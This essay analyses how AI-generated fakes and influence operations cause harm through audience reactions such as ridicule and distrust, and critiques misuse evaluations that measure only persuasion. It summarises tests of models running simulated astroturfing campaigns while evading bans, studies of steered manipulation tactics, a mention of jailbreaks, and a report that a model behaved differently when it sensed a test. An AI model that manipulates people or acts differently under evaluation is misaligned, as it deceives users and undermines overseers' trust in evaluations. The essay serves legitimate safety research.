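# Harms from AI content that work through audience reaction instead of deception

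## How content that fools nobody can still do harm

Generative AI can make text, images, audio and video that pass for human work or recordings of real events. These fakes can do harm even if they fool nobody. People who see through a fake, or only suspect one, may share it for a laugh, turn on the person it shows, or stop trusting genuine recordings. Much of the discussion of possible harms starts from the case where someone believes a fake and acts on that belief.

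In an invented case, someone makes a short video that falsely shows a town councillor, Marsh, taking an envelope of cash from a property developer. The video is a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Four people in the town watch it.

Dina believes the fake video of Marsh and votes against her at the next election. Owen knows the video is fake because Marsh's thumb passes through the envelope, but he can't stand Marsh, so he posts it with a rude caption. Within a week, teenagers are waving envelopes at her outside the supermarket. Lena can't tell whether the video is real and decides to stop believing clips of local politicians. A month later, a genuine recording comes out in which Pike, who sits on the council with Marsh, asks a contractor for a bribe. Pike dismisses it as another AI fake, like the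 one of Marsh, and Lena disregards it when she hears it. Researchers call what Pike gains by dismissing the recording this way the liar's dividend.

### From content to effect

The events in the town can be divided into five steps: content, exposure, judgement, response and effect. The content is the video. Exposure covers who sees it, how often and in what setting. Judgement is what a viewer concludes, either about this one video or, as with Lena, about a whole class of videos. The response is what the viewer then does, such as voting, sharing, jeering, denying or ignoring. The effect is what changes for somebody as a result, and harm appears only at this step. In *Lawful but Awful*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) makes a similar point about legislation, arguing that untrue information is not a harm merely because it exists and that regulators should look at how people share it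 and what it does to individuals and institutions.

The steps can also repeat, because one viewer's response often exposes the next viewer to the content. *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives an example in which Doug makes a deepfake of a public figure, Ethel, laughing at racist jokes. Hank believes it, is shocked, and shares it in good faith, leading more people to believe it. Owen's post could have the same result, though less innocently, because he is joking and some of his followers may not notice the thumb.

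The two kinds of harm differ at the judgement step, as Dina and Owen did. **Deception-mediated harm** occurs because someone believes false content or is persuaded by it. **Reaction-mediated harm** occurs through what people do after they recognise, suspect, mock or resent content, whether or not anyone believes it. A rough test is to imagine that everyone in town had known from the start that the video was fake. Marsh would have kept Dina's vote. Owen already knew, so the envelopes would still have been outside the supermarket. Lena might well have reached the same conclusion about political clips, and Pike would have had an even better precedent to point to.

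This video harms the woman in both ways at once. It can also harm people who don't appear in it, such as the residents who needed to know about Pike.

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Regina Rini and Cohen (2022) write that deepfakes "do not have to trick anyone in order to be harmful". They imagine a viral deepfake that shows a politician in a sexual act with a pig. Most people realise that it is probably fake but laugh anyway, until the politician has to call a press conference to deny it. On their view, the forced denial is a harm even if every listener accepts it, because it makes someone speak in public on a subject they had every reason to avoid. They argue that this is more than embarrassment, because compelled speech abuses a person specifically as a speaker, as forced confessions do. Even if the harm is only embarrassment, the politician is still worse off, and belief in the video played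 no part.

### Where the line is hard to draw

In May 2018 the Flemish Socialist Party released a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. As Rini and Cohen describe it, the mouth was out of sync with the rest of the face, and in the last line the fake Trump said the video was fake. Some commenters on the party's Facebook page apparently still believed it was real. Any harm that came about through those commenters worked through deception, whatever the maker intended.

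This differs from the usual approach, which classifies content by truth and intent. In Chesterman's version, misinformation is false but not malicious, disinformation is false and meant to deceive, and "mal-information" is meant to hurt someone and may be true. Lawmakers need categories like these to decide whom to hold responsible, though it is easy to make mistakes. Singapore's Media Literacy Council once listed satire as a kind of fake news and had to issue a correction. But the categories can't distinguish Dina's case from Owen's, because both watched the same false video by the same maker with the same motive.

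Sexual deepfakes that everyone knows to be fake are, for the most part, the clearest case of harm without deception. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 put the faces of celebrities on the bodies of pornographic performers. Forum members then ordered custom clips of particular actresses, so they knew the clips were fake. Rini and Cohen call the result "virtual domination", in which a real woman becomes a figure that strangers can pose as they like. When viewers circulate such a clip or taunt the woman with it, the harm works through audience reaction.

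Some definitions of a deepfake could exclude content that fools nobody. The European Union's AI Act, as the research programme AlgoSoc quotes it, requires that the content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Read literally, that could leave out a sexual clip with the word "fake" stamped across it. The philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, includes any synthetic media that use deep learning to put someone's likeness into sound, images or video, whether or not they look authentic. This broader definition is more useful here because how convincing a fake looks varies between harm through deception and harm through audience reaction.

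Kirkpatrick also discusses a case from an earlier paper by Öhman, in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman with technology that guarantees she can never find out and nobody else can ever see it. Kirkpatrick argues that the man still wrongs her, because he takes over her authority to decide what happens with her own image, but concedes that some readers won't share this intuition. If the intuition is right, the deepfake wrongs her without deceiving a viewer or provoking an audience, and we would miss this wrong if we only counted effects on people.

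A viewer can know that a clip is fake and still come away thinking worse of its target. In *Beyond Belief*, Keith Raymond Harris (2023) uses an example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. Some visitors to the Grand Canyon sincerely say that a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor is safe, but cannot make themselves step onto it. Harris concludes that associations below the level of belief can drive behaviour, and that disinformation can work on them directly. People may associate a candidate with an accusation even if most of them find it too outrageous to believe. Harris admits that there is little direct evidence that disinformation works this way.

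If a clip that viewers recognise as fake still changes how they mean to vote, the harm comes from their reaction and not from deception. The case is borderline, because the effect looks a lot like persuasion. Researchers could detect it by asking viewers how they mean to vote, but would miss it if they asked only whether the clip was real.

The last hard case involves a real photograph that some people dismissed as AI-generated. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated. Later verification confirmed it was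 authentic.

The photograph was real, so anyone who accepted the label "AI-generated" held a false belief. Viewers could make this mistake simply because they knew AI can produce such pictures, even if no maker of a fake planted the idea or wanted them to believe it. To the extent that AI fakes contributed, they did so by making people suspicious, which is reaction-mediated harm. The posts calling the photograph AI-generated, however, made a false claim and deceived the readers who believed it. Pike's denial likewise deceives the voters who accept it, whereas the fake video of Marsh only gave him something to point to. It therefore makes sense to identify the item in question before asking how it did harm.

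### The fear that people will stop believing anything

The idea that falsehood does its worst damage by destroying belief in general predates AI. In a 1974 interview, the political theorist Hannah Arendt said that if everybody always lies to you, the consequence is that "nobody believes anything any longer". She argued that a lying government has to keep changing its lies as politics shifts, so its citizens hear many lies instead of a single lasting one. Eventually they can't make up their minds about anything and lose the capacity to act and to judge, and she said you can then do what you please with them.

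Some propaganda seems intended to have an effect even if nobody believes it. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 came down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, the Kremlin and its affiliated media put out stories that could not all be true, including that Ukrainian jets had attacked the plane on American instructions and that NATO had been trying to hit Vladimir Putin's private plane. Harris points out that contradictory stories would be a self-defeating way to get people to believe any one of them. Spreading them makes more sense as a way to keep people from believing the true account.

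Deepfakes brought the worry back in a new form. For *The Emergence of Deepfake Technology* (2019), the business scholar Mika Westerlund reviewed 84 news articles from 11 companies and drew from them the idea that the greatest threat was that people "will come to regard everything as deception", which the articles already called "reality apathy". The review is evidence of what journalists and the experts they interviewed feared in 2018 and 2019, but it doesn't measure what audiences were doing.

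In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), Emilio Ferrara argues that when fakes are everywhere and hard to check, societies may drift into credulity, where people believe convincing fabrications, or into cynicism, where they believe nothing, even true evidence. Cynicism can be a reasonable policy for each person who adopts it. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If that is right, a viewer who can't tell real from fake would be wrong half the time whether she believed everything or nothing. She couldn't count on software either, because Farid says in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes now evade tools he created to spot them.

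Real viewers are rarely in quite that position, though, because they usually know something about where a clip came from. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* argues that when we rely on a photograph or video, we are really relying on the people and social practices around it. On this view, a deepfake is a sign that somebody has broken the rules, and much less of a threat to recordings themselves. Lena can ask who published the recording of Pike and whether they have been honest with her before, instead of studying thumbs and envelopes.

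That seems right, but it depends on Lena trusting the publisher. Alimardani and Rigot describe what happens when people lack a source they trust. During the attacks on Iran in June 2025, some Iranians, used to decades of state lies, assumed that the regime was inventing or exaggerating the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. They also distrusted Israeli evacuation warnings, and fake AI-generated alerts circulated among the official ones. Most of that distrust predated deepfakes, roughly as Arendt would have predicted, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from AI.

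### Influence operations and misuse evaluations

Marsh's deepfake could be one person's prank, but much of the concern about AI and public debate is about influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway public debate or decisions that rely wholly or partly on covert activity. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a recent one. An Iran-based operation placed almost 100 articles in online publications under the names of seven fictitious authors, using ChatGPT to revise the English. One of them, a supposed freelance writer named Ervin B. Hoskins, had a column on the war with Iran in a small Florida newspaper and bylines in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. OpenAI exposed the scheme on 8 October 2026.

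Until that date, any harm came mainly from deception, because editors and readers took Hoskins for a real journalist. Afterwards, harm could also come from suspicion. An editor who has read about Hoskins may hesitate over the next unknown freelancer who writes in about Iran, even if that freelancer is real.

AI developers and outside testers try to anticipate such uses with misuse evaluations, which test how much an AI model could help someone who wants to do harm. For influence operations, these include persuasion tests, which compare the beliefs or behaviour of people exposed to AI output with those of a control group. Such a test of the Marsh video would probably detect its effect on Dina. It would be much less likely to detect the effect on Owen, whose opinion of Marsh never changed, or the harm Pike did a month later with a different recording.

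## What current misuse evaluations measure

Someone who wanted to ruin Marsh with AI would need a model that can run a smear campaign and doesn't refuse to. The campaign would also have to work on the people who see it. Testers usually examine ability, refusal and effect on the audience separately, because a model may refuse to do something it can do, or may try hard to persuade people and fail.

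### Running a campaign on simulated platforms

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models could run an influence operation largely by themselves. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes the test. Testers put the model in a simulated environment with several social media platforms. They give it tools to create or acquire accounts, post, and track how the posts perform, then tell it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The environment bans some accounts and limits how fast they can act, as a real platform might, so the model has to adapt to keep the campaign going.

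There are two scenarios. In one, the model runs an astroturfing campaign, which passes off organised activity as the spontaneous views of ordinary people, to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them with emotionally charged messages. Each scenario runs eight times at each of three difficulty levels, or 48 runs in all. The level determines the number of fake personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Each run gets a score out of 32 for how well the model executed the campaign, and Anthropic reports each scenario's median score at the hardest level.

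To find out what the model can do, Anthropic runs the test on a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to avoid harm. This version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 on voter suppression and 28.5 on polarization. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 23.5 and 26. The fully trained models refused both tasks, so these scores don't measure what an ordinary customer could get Claude to do.

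Anthropic compares the results with two tiers of risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. A Tier 2 model must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust, and manipulate someone's beliefs over a long period without the person noticing.

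Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored at or near the top of what the test could measure, so the test no longer clearly separated models close to the threshold. The test also used Claude to simulate the people the model was trying to influence. Tier 2 depends partly on whether a person comes to trust the model and whether a change of belief lasts, and a test with simulated users can't establish either.

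The near-ceiling scores matter because Anthropic's verdict changed over a fairly small part of the scale. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic judged the helpful-only model "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation", although it scored 26 out of 32 on polarization. Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points more in that scenario and six more on voter suppression. Few points remain on the scale, and it is hard to say what they would mean. These scores are no longer the newest, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new system card, lists a section on malicious influence campaigns.

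A model scores higher by running the campaign well, which includes coping with bans. The polarization scenario covers more than deception, because the model doesn't have to make anyone believe something false. True messages can inflame people too. But the test can't measure how real people react when they work out that the accounts are fake. If some of Marsh's neighbours spotted a network of fake accounts and stopped trusting strangers who post about the council, that would harm the town. In the simulation, detection mainly appears as a ban for the model to get around. Tier 2 is even narrower, because its definition excludes targets who notice the manipulation.

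A bigger simulation wouldn't solve this by itself. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes a system that simulates whole influence campaigns on a controlled platform with up to 100,000 agents. It records the actors, their objectives, who was exposed to what, and how far the campaign moved the population on "configured belief variables", which are beliefs the experimenter sets up in advance. An experimenter could presumably add a variable for trust in genuine news, but would then need a rule, or a model's estimate, for how much a fake lowers that trust, which is what we would want the experiment to find out.

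### Measuring whether real people change their minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The researchers consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's right to make up their own mind.

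Current misuse evaluations measure *propensity* and *persuasive efficacy*. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Persuasive efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they interact with the model, compared with a control group.

In the policy studies, each participant first rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that argued for one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. For half of those who chatted, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, a condition they call explicit steering. For the other half, they gave the model the same kind of covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Everyone then rated the policy again.

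The researchers also tested whether people would act on their new views by asking them to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the US, to a campaigning non-profit. In the finance studies, participants could stake a smaller bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen, and in the health studies they could spend their bonus on a trial of a food supplement. The non-profits, funds and supplements were fictional, which the researchers explained afterwards.

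Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. In an invented example, 25% of the people who read the cards switch sides, compared with 40% of those who talk to the model. The odds of switching are 25 to 75, or one third, in the card group and 40 to 60, or two thirds, in the model group, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. The cards were slanted too, so the ratio doesn't compare the model's effect with that of seeing nothing, and more persuasive cards make the model look weaker.

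The model did best in finance, where both ways of instructing it worked better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to stake their bonus. In public policy, both worked better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting signatures, but the researchers found no significant effect on donations. In health, explicit steering led more people to switch their preferred supplement, but people who talked to the model without that steering were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health.

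Results in one country poorly predicted results in another. Significant differences appeared in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action in the health and policy studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A single persuasion score for a model would not show these differences.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" a group of people. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. Yet the steered and unsteered versions didn't differ significantly in how much they influenced people on policy.

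Some tactics may even have put people off. Participants were less likely to change their belief or take the action the model promoted in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, whereas othering and attempts to make participants doubt their environment were associated with more belief change. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for multiple comparisons, so I wouldn't rely on them much. But if people did resent being guilt-tripped, their resentment would have lowered the model's efficacy score, even though it might itself be a harm.

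Under this scoring, a strong reaction against the model looks the same as no effect. Suppose someone's support for a policy that the model backs starts at 40. They count as having switched if it ends above 50. If it falls to 20 because the model annoyed them, they count the same as someone who stayed at 40.

The propensity measure does better here because it counts an attack on a group whether or not the participant is convinced. The researchers also asked participants about their trust in AI, which is different from asking whether they still trust genuine news or recordings. The studies miss most of what happened to Marsh because each participant talked to a model privately, in text, with no audience to laugh, share or join in. Akbulut and colleagues say that their method only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies, and that they didn't test the use of AI to make content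 for influence campaigns.

### Measuring whether a model is willing to try

A model that refuses to write propaganda is less useful to a propagandist, however persuasive it could be. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), by Kowal, Timm and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, therefore measures whether a model attempts persuasion, not whether it succeeds. In its benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, one model is told to persuade, and a second model plays the person to be persuaded over several turns of conversation. A third model then reads the persuader's messages and judges whether they attempt persuasion.

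The topics range from harmless opinions through conspiracy theories to things almost everyone would agree are harmful, such as encouraging someone to join a terrorist group. Many of the models tested were often willing to try to persuade people even on harmful topics, and jailbreaking them (using tricks to get past their safeguards) could make them more willing.

A model's score rises whenever it tries to persuade, even if the attempt is hopeless. This is useful here because content can count even if nobody believes it. A clumsy conspiracy post that readers only laugh at would count, but only because the model was trying to persuade, since the benchmark doesn't measure readers' reactions. Owen's rude caption might not count at all, because he wasn't trying to convince anybody. A developer could train a model to refuse every request in the benchmark and still have one that will write the caption.

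Tests of willingness also rely on a model behaving as it would with a real user. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises the concern that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit differed from FAR.AI's test, but a model that refuses because it suspects a test would look safer than it is in either.

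### OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion elsewhere

OpenAI used to measure how persuasive its models were before releasing them. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track severe risks from its models, originally listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The first version, from 2023, rated a model "medium" risk if its content was about as good at changing beliefs as typical human writing, such as a news article. In one of the tests, human raters compared the model's arguments with replies people had written on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The test scored only how convincing the arguments were, so it gave no credit to an argument that made readers angry or suspicious without convincing them.

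In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would deal with them through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

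The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told *Fortune* that OpenAI's downgrading of deception seemed like a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on journalism and technology policy, argued that OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states.

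OpenAI has a point about severity. One smear campaign against a councillor is far less serious than thousands of deaths, and it would be odd to hold back a model over that campaign alone. But a high threshold for the worst single event is a poor way to catch harm spread across many small incidents. Reaction-mediated harm is especially likely to be missed because it often takes this form and has no standard test, so it would also be hard to classify as measurable.

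Investigations of real campaigns can pick up some of what the old tests missed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two campaigns, including the one behind the fictitious journalist Ervin B. Hoskins, and discusses the impact of each. Investigators can look at how far a campaign spread, sometimes using the six-category Breakout Scale, and can read real people's responses. They could notice that readers were mocking the posts or accusing each other of being bots. But they can only do this once the campaign is under way, which is too late to inform the decision to release the model.

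### Adding up the harm across an audience

How much could a persuasion score miss? Here is an invented example. A fake video reaches 100,000 people, of whom 5% believe it, 60% recognise it as fake and 35% are unsure. We can write the total harm as

*H = (5,000 × b) + (60,000 × r) + (35,000 × u) + T*

where *b*, *r* and *u* are the average harm that comes about through each believer, each person who recognises the fake, and each person who is unsure. *T* is the further harm from any change in how far people trust genuine items.

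A persuasion score helps us estimate only the first term, 5,000 × *b*, and we would still need to know how many people will see the video and how much damage each new believer does. If the testers also ask about voting, they may measure a small part of the second term.

Twelve times as many people recognise the fake as believe it, so the two groups do equal harm in total if each person who recognises it does, on average, a twelfth as much harm as a believer. This is possible even if most of them do no harm. If 55,000 scroll past and 5,000 join in the mockery, each mocker only has to do as much harm as a believer.

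The score can also rank two fakes in the wrong order. Suppose that a believer does 1 unit of harm, someone who recognises the video does 0.1, and someone who is unsure does 0.05. Leaving *T* aside, the total is 5,000 + 6,000 + 1,750, or 12,750 units. Now take a cruder video, which 1% believe, 90% recognise and 9% are unsure about. Because it is also funnier and more humiliating, each person who recognises it does 0.2 units of harm. The total is 1,000 + 18,000 + 450, or 19,450 units. That is about 50% more harm than the first video does, even though the harm due to belief is 80% lower.

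For *T*, suppose that each of the original 100,000 viewers sees ten genuine political clips over the next month, and that the fake makes them wrongly dismiss two more in every hundred. Viewers would then reject true recordings 20,000 times, compared with 5,000 people who believed the false one. Rejecting a true clip may well matter less than believing a false one, especially if the clip is about a minor issue such as parking, but it would matter a good deal if the clip were the recording of Pike.

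I chose all these numbers, so they show only that a persuasion score *could* miss most of the harm, not that it usually does. The true value of *r* might be negative, because people who recognise the fake can warn their friends or defend Marsh, and if enough of them do, they reduce the overall harm. *T* could also be negative if viewers become more careful about fakes but still trust genuine clips.

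The formula also oversimplifies. Harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people involved. A thousand jeering strangers may be much more than ten times as bad as a hundred, and a few changed votes may do nothing unless the election is close. The groups also affect each other, as when Owen's joke reaches someone who takes it seriously. But these complications are no reason to set every term after the first to zero, which we do in practice if we treat a low persuasion score as a low risk of harm.

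### Why evaluators measure persuasion anyway

The best argument for testing persuasion instead of audience reaction is that evaluators want to know what a new model makes possible that wasn't possible before, not how much harm a fake could do in total. People could make humiliating fakes years ago, and audiences can react cruelly even to crude ones. Persuasion, by contrast, should grow as models become more capable, and researchers can measure it with a control group. How people react to a known fake depends on who is in it, what else is in the news and who shares it first, and no developer can predict all that before release.

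I think this is a good reason to test persuasion, but it is less clear that persuasion is the only part that grows. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. They also cite large experiments by Hackenburg and others, in which a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts it packed into its answers, rather than on its scale. So a more capable model may well be more persuasive, but we can't assume that persuasiveness increases at the same rate as capability.

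Persuading people in an experiment also doesn't mean that a real campaign would succeed. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether those campaigns sway public opinion. Operators don't seem to need the strongest models either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the influence operations used its top class of models, Fable and Mythos. However, the report covers only notable cases that Anthropic caught, and access to Mythos is restricted, so better models could still make a difference.

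More importantly, capability can increase the audience. Suppose a better model lets one person run ten times as many accounts, and the fake from the example now reaches a million people. If they respond in the same proportions, the persuasion rate is still 5%, but that now means 50,000 believers instead of 5,000. Another 600,000 people know that the video is fake and can mock it, resent it or grow suspicious of other videos. A test like Anthropic's, which scores how well a model runs a campaign, might detect this growth, but a test of how well a model argues with one person at a time would not.

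Researchers could measure some effects besides persuasion before release. DeepMind's participants were already answering questions about their trust in AI, and in a similar study, researchers could show people a fake and then ask whether they believe a genuine clip. Ridicule and harassment are harder to measure. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their experiments low because causing participants real harm isn't defensible, and the same rule would stop researchers from getting a crowd to harass a real councillor.

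## What happens after an influence campaign is detected

Researchers can't incite harassment of a real councillor as an experiment, but they can study what happens after real influence operations are exposed. Exposure usually makes a campaign less persuasive, because people have less reason to listen to an account they know is fake. But it can also make people doubt real accounts.

### From discovery to distrust

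In an invented sequel to the Marsh affair, somebody pays for 30 fake accounts to attack Marsh on the town's online forum, which has 1,000 accounts. A researcher notices that several of them post the same sentence within a minute of each other. She publishes her findings, and the forum removes 25 of the 30. The local paper runs the headline "Bots flood town forum". Dina used to assume that nearly everyone on the forum was real, but now she guesses that one account in five is fake. The man running the accounts sends the article to his client as proof that the whole town is talking about the campaign.

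Fake accounts made up 3% of the forum before the clean-up and about 0.5% after it, or five out of 975, yet Dina now trusts the forum less. She guesses that one account in five is fake, which would be 195 accounts, so she doubts the equivalent of 190 genuine neighbours.

Other readers could react differently. Lena, who had assumed that half the forum was fake, might find 3% reassuring if the paper printed the figure. Whether exposing a campaign raises or lowers suspicion depends on what people already believed and what they learn about the campaign's size.

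Investigators can document most of this sequence. They know which accounts they found, anyone can count the news stories, and the operator's boasts sometimes leak. Dina's change of mind is harder to document, because somebody would have had to ask her how much of the forum she thought was fake both before and after she read the paper. Hardly anyone does this in real cases, so claims about wider distrust are usually inferences.

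### Perception hacking

Some operators try to cause Dina's mistake on purpose. **Perception hacking** means gaining influence by making people believe that a manipulation campaign is large and effective, whatever its real reach. Gleicher (2020), then head of security policy at Facebook (now Meta), called it "an attempt to weaponize uncertainty to sow distrust and division" in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, published shortly before that year's US presidential election. He argued that as fake accounts found it harder to go unnoticed for long, their operators began to exploit the public's expectation that interference was everywhere.

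His main example came from the 2018 US midterm elections. In the last hours of the campaign, people who said they were the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, claimed to be running thousands of fake accounts that could sway results across the country. Their website had an election countdown timer and, as evidence, a list of nearly a hundred Instagram accounts, all recently created. A 2021 commentary for the University of Southern California quotes Facebook's later verdict that these were "hardly the hallmark of a sophisticated operation".

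The Indian news site Udayavani reported at the time that Facebook had already shut down most of the accounts on the list and blocked the rest. Gleicher said then that the effort behind the website might have been connected to the Internet Research Agency, but that Facebook wasn't best placed to say definitively. By 2021, Facebook was attributing the website to the agency outright.

If the operators of an influence campaign falsely boast that they fooled many people, a voter could believe them without seeing any of the campaign's posts. She might then doubt the election result or decide that voting is pointless. That would still be deception, but about the campaign and not about any candidate. If the operators don't boast and she overestimates the campaign after reading an accurate news story, there is no false claim for her to believe, and any harm comes entirely from her reaction.

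Gleicher's second example was an Iranian operation in 2020 that emailed people unsubstantiated claims that it had hacked US voting systems. The operators also tried to spread the claim through a fake Facebook account. Facebook investigated further and found a network of mostly dormant accounts and pages, with about 120 followers on Facebook and 700 on Instagram. Those numbers don't measure how many people read the emails, but they suggest the operators had a much smaller presence on the platform than a frightened voter might have imagined.

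Gleicher urged people to see these campaigns as "small and ineffective" and warned that overstating them was what their operators wanted. Facebook had its own reasons to prefer that description, since large and effective campaigns would have reflected badly on its security. One of the networks he announced that day had around 54,500 Instagram followers, about half of them in the US, which is a small but not negligible number for Instagram. Neither he nor the later Facebook report measured whether the boasts of 2018 and 2020 made anyone trust the elections less, so there is very little evidence about the effect of these attempts, although the attempts themselves are well documented.

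### More fake content, but not much better

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, examined nine case studies for Graphika, a company that tracks online influence campaigns. They found that AI had helped influence operations produce more content, faster, but the quality remained low and few real people engaged with it. Many researchers had expected these operations to become more convincing when generative AI became widely available.

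CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them posing as news outlets or political organisations. Its sites carried nearly identical headlines, and the operators sometimes accidentally left their AI prompts in the articles. Spamouflage, a pro-China operation, used AI-generated presenters whose lips didn't match their words. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe the typical output as "improbable, often laughable", and say researchers can easily spot campaigns like these.

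Investigators judged reach mainly by publicly visible engagement, which can mislead in either direction. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, gained 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some of its videos had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. Individual CopyCop posts got little engagement, but VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, reported that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

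Low engagement is good evidence that a campaign didn't win many supporters, but weaker evidence that it did no harm, because engagement figures capture little of people's disbelief. Someone may watch ten seconds of a robotic newsreader, conclude that half of YouTube is fake and scroll on, and YouTube will count a view at most. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy worry that mass-produced content pollutes the internet and distracts people, but their case studies don't measure these effects either.

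The sample also includes only campaigns that somebody detected. A campaign with good grammar and believable faces would be less likely to appear in it, and models have improved since the report came out in November 2025. The sample is therefore better evidence that crude, obvious fakes have become common than that good ones are rare.

In a few cases we can see the audience recognising the fakes as they arrive. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes a network of more than 500 Telegram accounts. Graphika found the network in late 2024, and it was still active a year later. The accounts posed as ordinary people, such as US citizens living near the southern border, and posted pro-Russian comments that a language model had probably written. Some profiles accidentally included the prompt.

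On 12 December 2024, a channel about Latin American immigration to the US shared a light-hearted video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den in Lima. Within minutes the network posted 28 indignant replies, many about the US government's priorities and some about Ukraine. It also left 45 comments on the Israel–Hamas war and US immigration policy under an advertisement for a skincare product.

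Members of the targeted channels called out the bots, and administrators deleted posts and banned accounts. One Russian-speaking member wrote, "I'm so fed up with the bots, where is the admin." Graphika concludes that this resistance reduced the network's impact. A persuasion test would also show little impact, since it is hard to imagine the skincare comments changing anyone's mind about Ukraine.

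Still, the members had to put up with the comments and somebody had to delete them, which is a modest harm. The harm would be greater if regulars began to suspect each other, or if an administrator banned a real newcomer with clumsy English. Both are plausible, but Graphika doesn't report either.

### Fakes aimed at fact-checkers and funders

Some operators deliberately send their fakes to the people most likely to recognize them as fake. Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that impersonates European authorities, journalists and researchers, often with AI-generated voices. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, it promoted a fake film called *Olympics Has Fallen*, which imitated Tom Cruise. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, its posts mostly don't reach people outside its own network of accounts.

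The operators therefore contact journalists directly. In 2024 the research groups Check First and Reset Tech described how the operators emailed newsrooms and fact-checkers, or tagged them on X, posing as concerned members of the public who wanted a suspicious video checked. The researchers counted more than 800 targeted organisations. In a 2025 follow-up, they found 587 separate pieces of content from the previous eight months, compared with 230 from the year to June 2024. The operators had made most of the new material with AI tools.

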